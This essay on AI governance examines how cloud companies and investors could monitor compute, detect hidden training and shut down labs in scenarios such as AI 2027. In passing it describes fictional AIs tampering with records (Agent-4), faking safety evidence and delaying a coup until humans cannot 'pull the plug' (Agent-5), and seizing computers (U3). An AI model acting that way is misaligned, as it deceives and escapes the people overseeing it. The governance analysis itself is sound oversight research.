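Researchers have proposed using cloud companies' position to make AI safer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can regulate AI through compute, because it is easy to detect, withhold and measure, and comes from very few suppliers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, apply this idea to the companies that rent out compute, which they want to protect models from theft, record how much compute large customers use, check what customers report and, in some cases, refuse service to those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already have similar duties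 to identify their customers and turn some away.

According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company's billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to estimate how much compute it used. To find out what data a lab trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, the cloud company would need to see the lab's code and data. One possible solution is confidential computing, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a way for customers to prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest.

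Training differs physically from running a finished model. In training, after the model produces an answer, the computer must also calculate how to adjust the model's weights. This step takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer and uses more energy, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether five-second recordings of the electric current to a chip can reveal training, but its experiments used a single chip, and a frontier data center has tens of thousands.

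*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that cloud companies already collect many of the necessary records for billing and fraud detection, and that automatic workload classification works well when customers cooperate. But as of April 2026, no published study had measured how often detection based on power use raises false alarms. Each cloud company also sees only the work on its own machines.

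These methods would only partly help the committee in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 is dangerous because of its goals, and power use does not reveal a model's goals. A ban on all training would also have prevented OpenBrain from building Safer-1. But a cloud company could warn the committee if OpenBrain was using far more compute for training than it had promised. The cloud company would have its own records of this, and the committee would need them because Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could tamper with OpenBrain's records.

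*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026 by Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, proposes a slowdown that would need this kind of accounting. AI companies would log what they use their compute for and publish the totals. In the paper's example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that better auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A cloud company's bills could help confirm the total compute used, but not whether a particular experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable.

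Such a slowdown should worry a cloud investor much less than a shutdown would. If a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, as Dean forecast for the leading lab in 2027, the change in the example moves $46 billion of that away from capabilities research, but the cloud company still collects the full $100 billion. The lab might struggle to find enough customers for the extra capacity, but it would have some new revenue to help pay for the compute.

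Cloud companies have a conflict of interest as overseers. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and a report that Anthropic had broken a rule could reduce the value of that stake. Heim and colleagues discuss the close ties between labs and large cloud companies, and want the rules they propose to apply even when a company supplies compute to its own lab. A legal duty to report would help, because Amazon would no longer decide whether to make a report that could hurt its own investment. The United States began to create such duties covering foreign customers under a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

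### Why leaving the cloud companies out could mislead

If OpenBrain rented its computers, the cloud company that owned them could also stop Agent-4, a power that *AI 2027* seems to give only to OpenBrain and the government. This would matter most in the scenario's race ending. In December 2027, Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 built, puts off an open coup because humans could still "pull the plug". The cloud company's engineers would be among those humans, and they could shut down the computers without OpenBrain's permission.

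The cloud companies would still need a reason to shut Agent-5 down. By then it has given the committee convincing false evidence that it is safe, and it could probably convince a cloud company too. The company might also be using Agent-5 to run its data centers. A separate owner therefore improves the odds of a shutdown mainly in October, when human researchers are still warning about Agent-4 and the public has just read their memo.

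Payment terms could also make a lab's leaders more reluctant to vote for a slowdown. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. A chief executive on the committee would know this without a reminder from the investor. But OpenBrain's slowdown in October lasts only weeks, and a lab with Anthropic's cash reserves could easily afford that.

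A license like Microsoft's creates a problem that money cannot solve, because the investor could keep using OpenBrain's models after the committee restricted OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has reached AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. If OpenBrain's investor had the rights that Microsoft obtained from OpenAI in October 2025, it could keep running and adapting Agent-3-mini, and use it to speed up its own AI research even if the committee stopped OpenBrain from using Agent-4. Until an expert panel verified the AGI claim, the investor might also have a right to study Agent-4 as part of OpenBrain's research.

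The government could close that gap by ordering both companies to slow down. In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down five trailing American AI projects in November, presumably including the investor's. But the committee's vote in October covers only OpenBrain, so the investor would have several weeks to catch up. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is a small precedent. The risk is greater for a lab with OpenAI's contracts than for one with Anthropic's, because the published descriptions of Amazon's and Google's financing agreements mention no comparable license.

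An investor that trains its own models could speed up the race even without a license. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes a mathematical model of two firms racing toward a disaster. If the firms trust each other very little, they always race until the disaster happens. At an intermediate level of trust, they may both stop at once or both race on. Detecting slightly faster whether the other firm has stopped can make stopping less likely there, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough.

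A cloud investor can see much of its partner's compute use, while the partner sees little of the investor's. If similar reasoning applies when only one side can see the other's compute use, the investor would be tempted to wait for the lab to stop, and the lab would hesitate because it could not check whether the investor had stopped too. But an investor whose own models are behind might welcome a rule that slows the leader. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies ask for such a rule in July 2027, but the President sides with OpenBrain.

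### Why leaving them out may do little harm

Investors and lab leaders usually want similar things. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the core of its business plan. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company that already believes this needs no pressure from Amazon to keep pursuing it. In a scenario where a lab races ahead because of a rival, an investor who also wants to win gives the lab another reason to make the same choice.

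But the labs' own wishes may be changing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 executives and researchers at the labs increasingly thought they could not safely slow down alone and were asking governments and rivals for restraint. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

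Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports shared measures but warns that loss does not reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning. No investor is known to have objected to these proposals, which are not yet binding. If the labs did adopt limits, an investor with a large stake might, for the first time, want to go faster than the lab, and a scenario without investors would leave out that disagreement.

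Governments can overrule both the cloud companies and the AI labs. The order against Fable 5 worked within hours, and nothing in Amazon's or Google's contracts could have prevented it. The President in *AI 2027* has even greater powers. This is probably the best reason for a scenario to focus on officials, because an investor who disagreed with them could do little more than lobby or sue.

But the effect of an order often depends on the companies that carry it out. For example, the cloud companies limited the damage to Anthropic by interpreting the Pentagon's designation narrowly. In a crisis like the one in *AI 2027*, officials would have to ask the cloud companies which machines were running Agent-4 and how to disconnect them without shutting down hospitals and banks. The companies might not be able to refuse, but their answers would affect what officials thought was possible.

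Events would move too fast for contracts to matter if a lab went from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in a few months. But *AI 2027* says progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower, in which case the two months from the October vote to superintelligence would become ten. That would be enough time to give 90 days' notice, renegotiate a payment or find another supplier. Contracts also matter earlier, because they influence how much compute a lab has when the crisis begins and how much revenue it needs.

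No investor is known to have decided whether a lab paused training or released a model, which also supports leaving investors out of the scenarios. But no lab has yet paused long enough to cost its investors much money, so this is weak evidence about how they would react to a slowdown of six months or more.

An investor would add little to the pressure that the committee already feels, so the stronger case is for leaving investors out of the vote. After the vote, someone has to switch off the machines, check that they stay off and stop other companies from using the same technology. Cloud companies would be involved in all of this, so the stronger case is for including them at that stage.

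### Which scenarios need changing

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs the largest correction. In that ending, the trailing companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain in November 2027. But a company like Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute and could hand over only its contracts, so the President would have to deal with the companies that own it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

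These companies, including those with no leading AI project to give up, could ask for guaranteed payments or seats on the enlarged committee. If they got seats, the committee would have members who earned most of their money outside OpenBrain. OpenBrain's executives would find it harder to take secret control of the AI systems, because more people with different interests would be watching. The slowdown might also take longer to arrange. The race ending would need only a short added scene in which a cloud company sees the leaked memo, considers cutting off OpenBrain and decides not to.

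The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario should specify whether its three competing labs share suppliers and investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic now share Amazon. A common supplier could decide which lab got the next chips, and so which one led. It could also make a joint slowdown easier by confirming to each lab that the others had reduced their training, if the labs let it share that information. This confirmation would provide the fast detection that makes stopping stable in the race model Clark describes.

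*AI 2040* describes about a decade of slow, cautious development, so it has to explain what happens to the labs' payments to the cloud companies. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036. Governments could cancel such contracts, cover the losses or let the labs use the capacity to serve customers, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal. Each choice would give those companies a different reason to support the agreement or lobby against it.

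Clymer's story needs less revision. U3's makers ignore the warnings because of competition, and an investor would probably have done the same. Clymer could usefully add whether someone outside the company could still shut down its computers after U3 took control of them. Aschenbrenner already expects the cloud companies to join the government's project, so he would mainly need to add what they might demand in return.

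Tabletop exercises would be the cheapest way to test these changes. One player could run a cloud company that owns shares in two labs, trains its own model and sees only how much compute each lab uses. The organizers could then run the same crisis with and without that player, and compare how often the labs slowed down and for how long.
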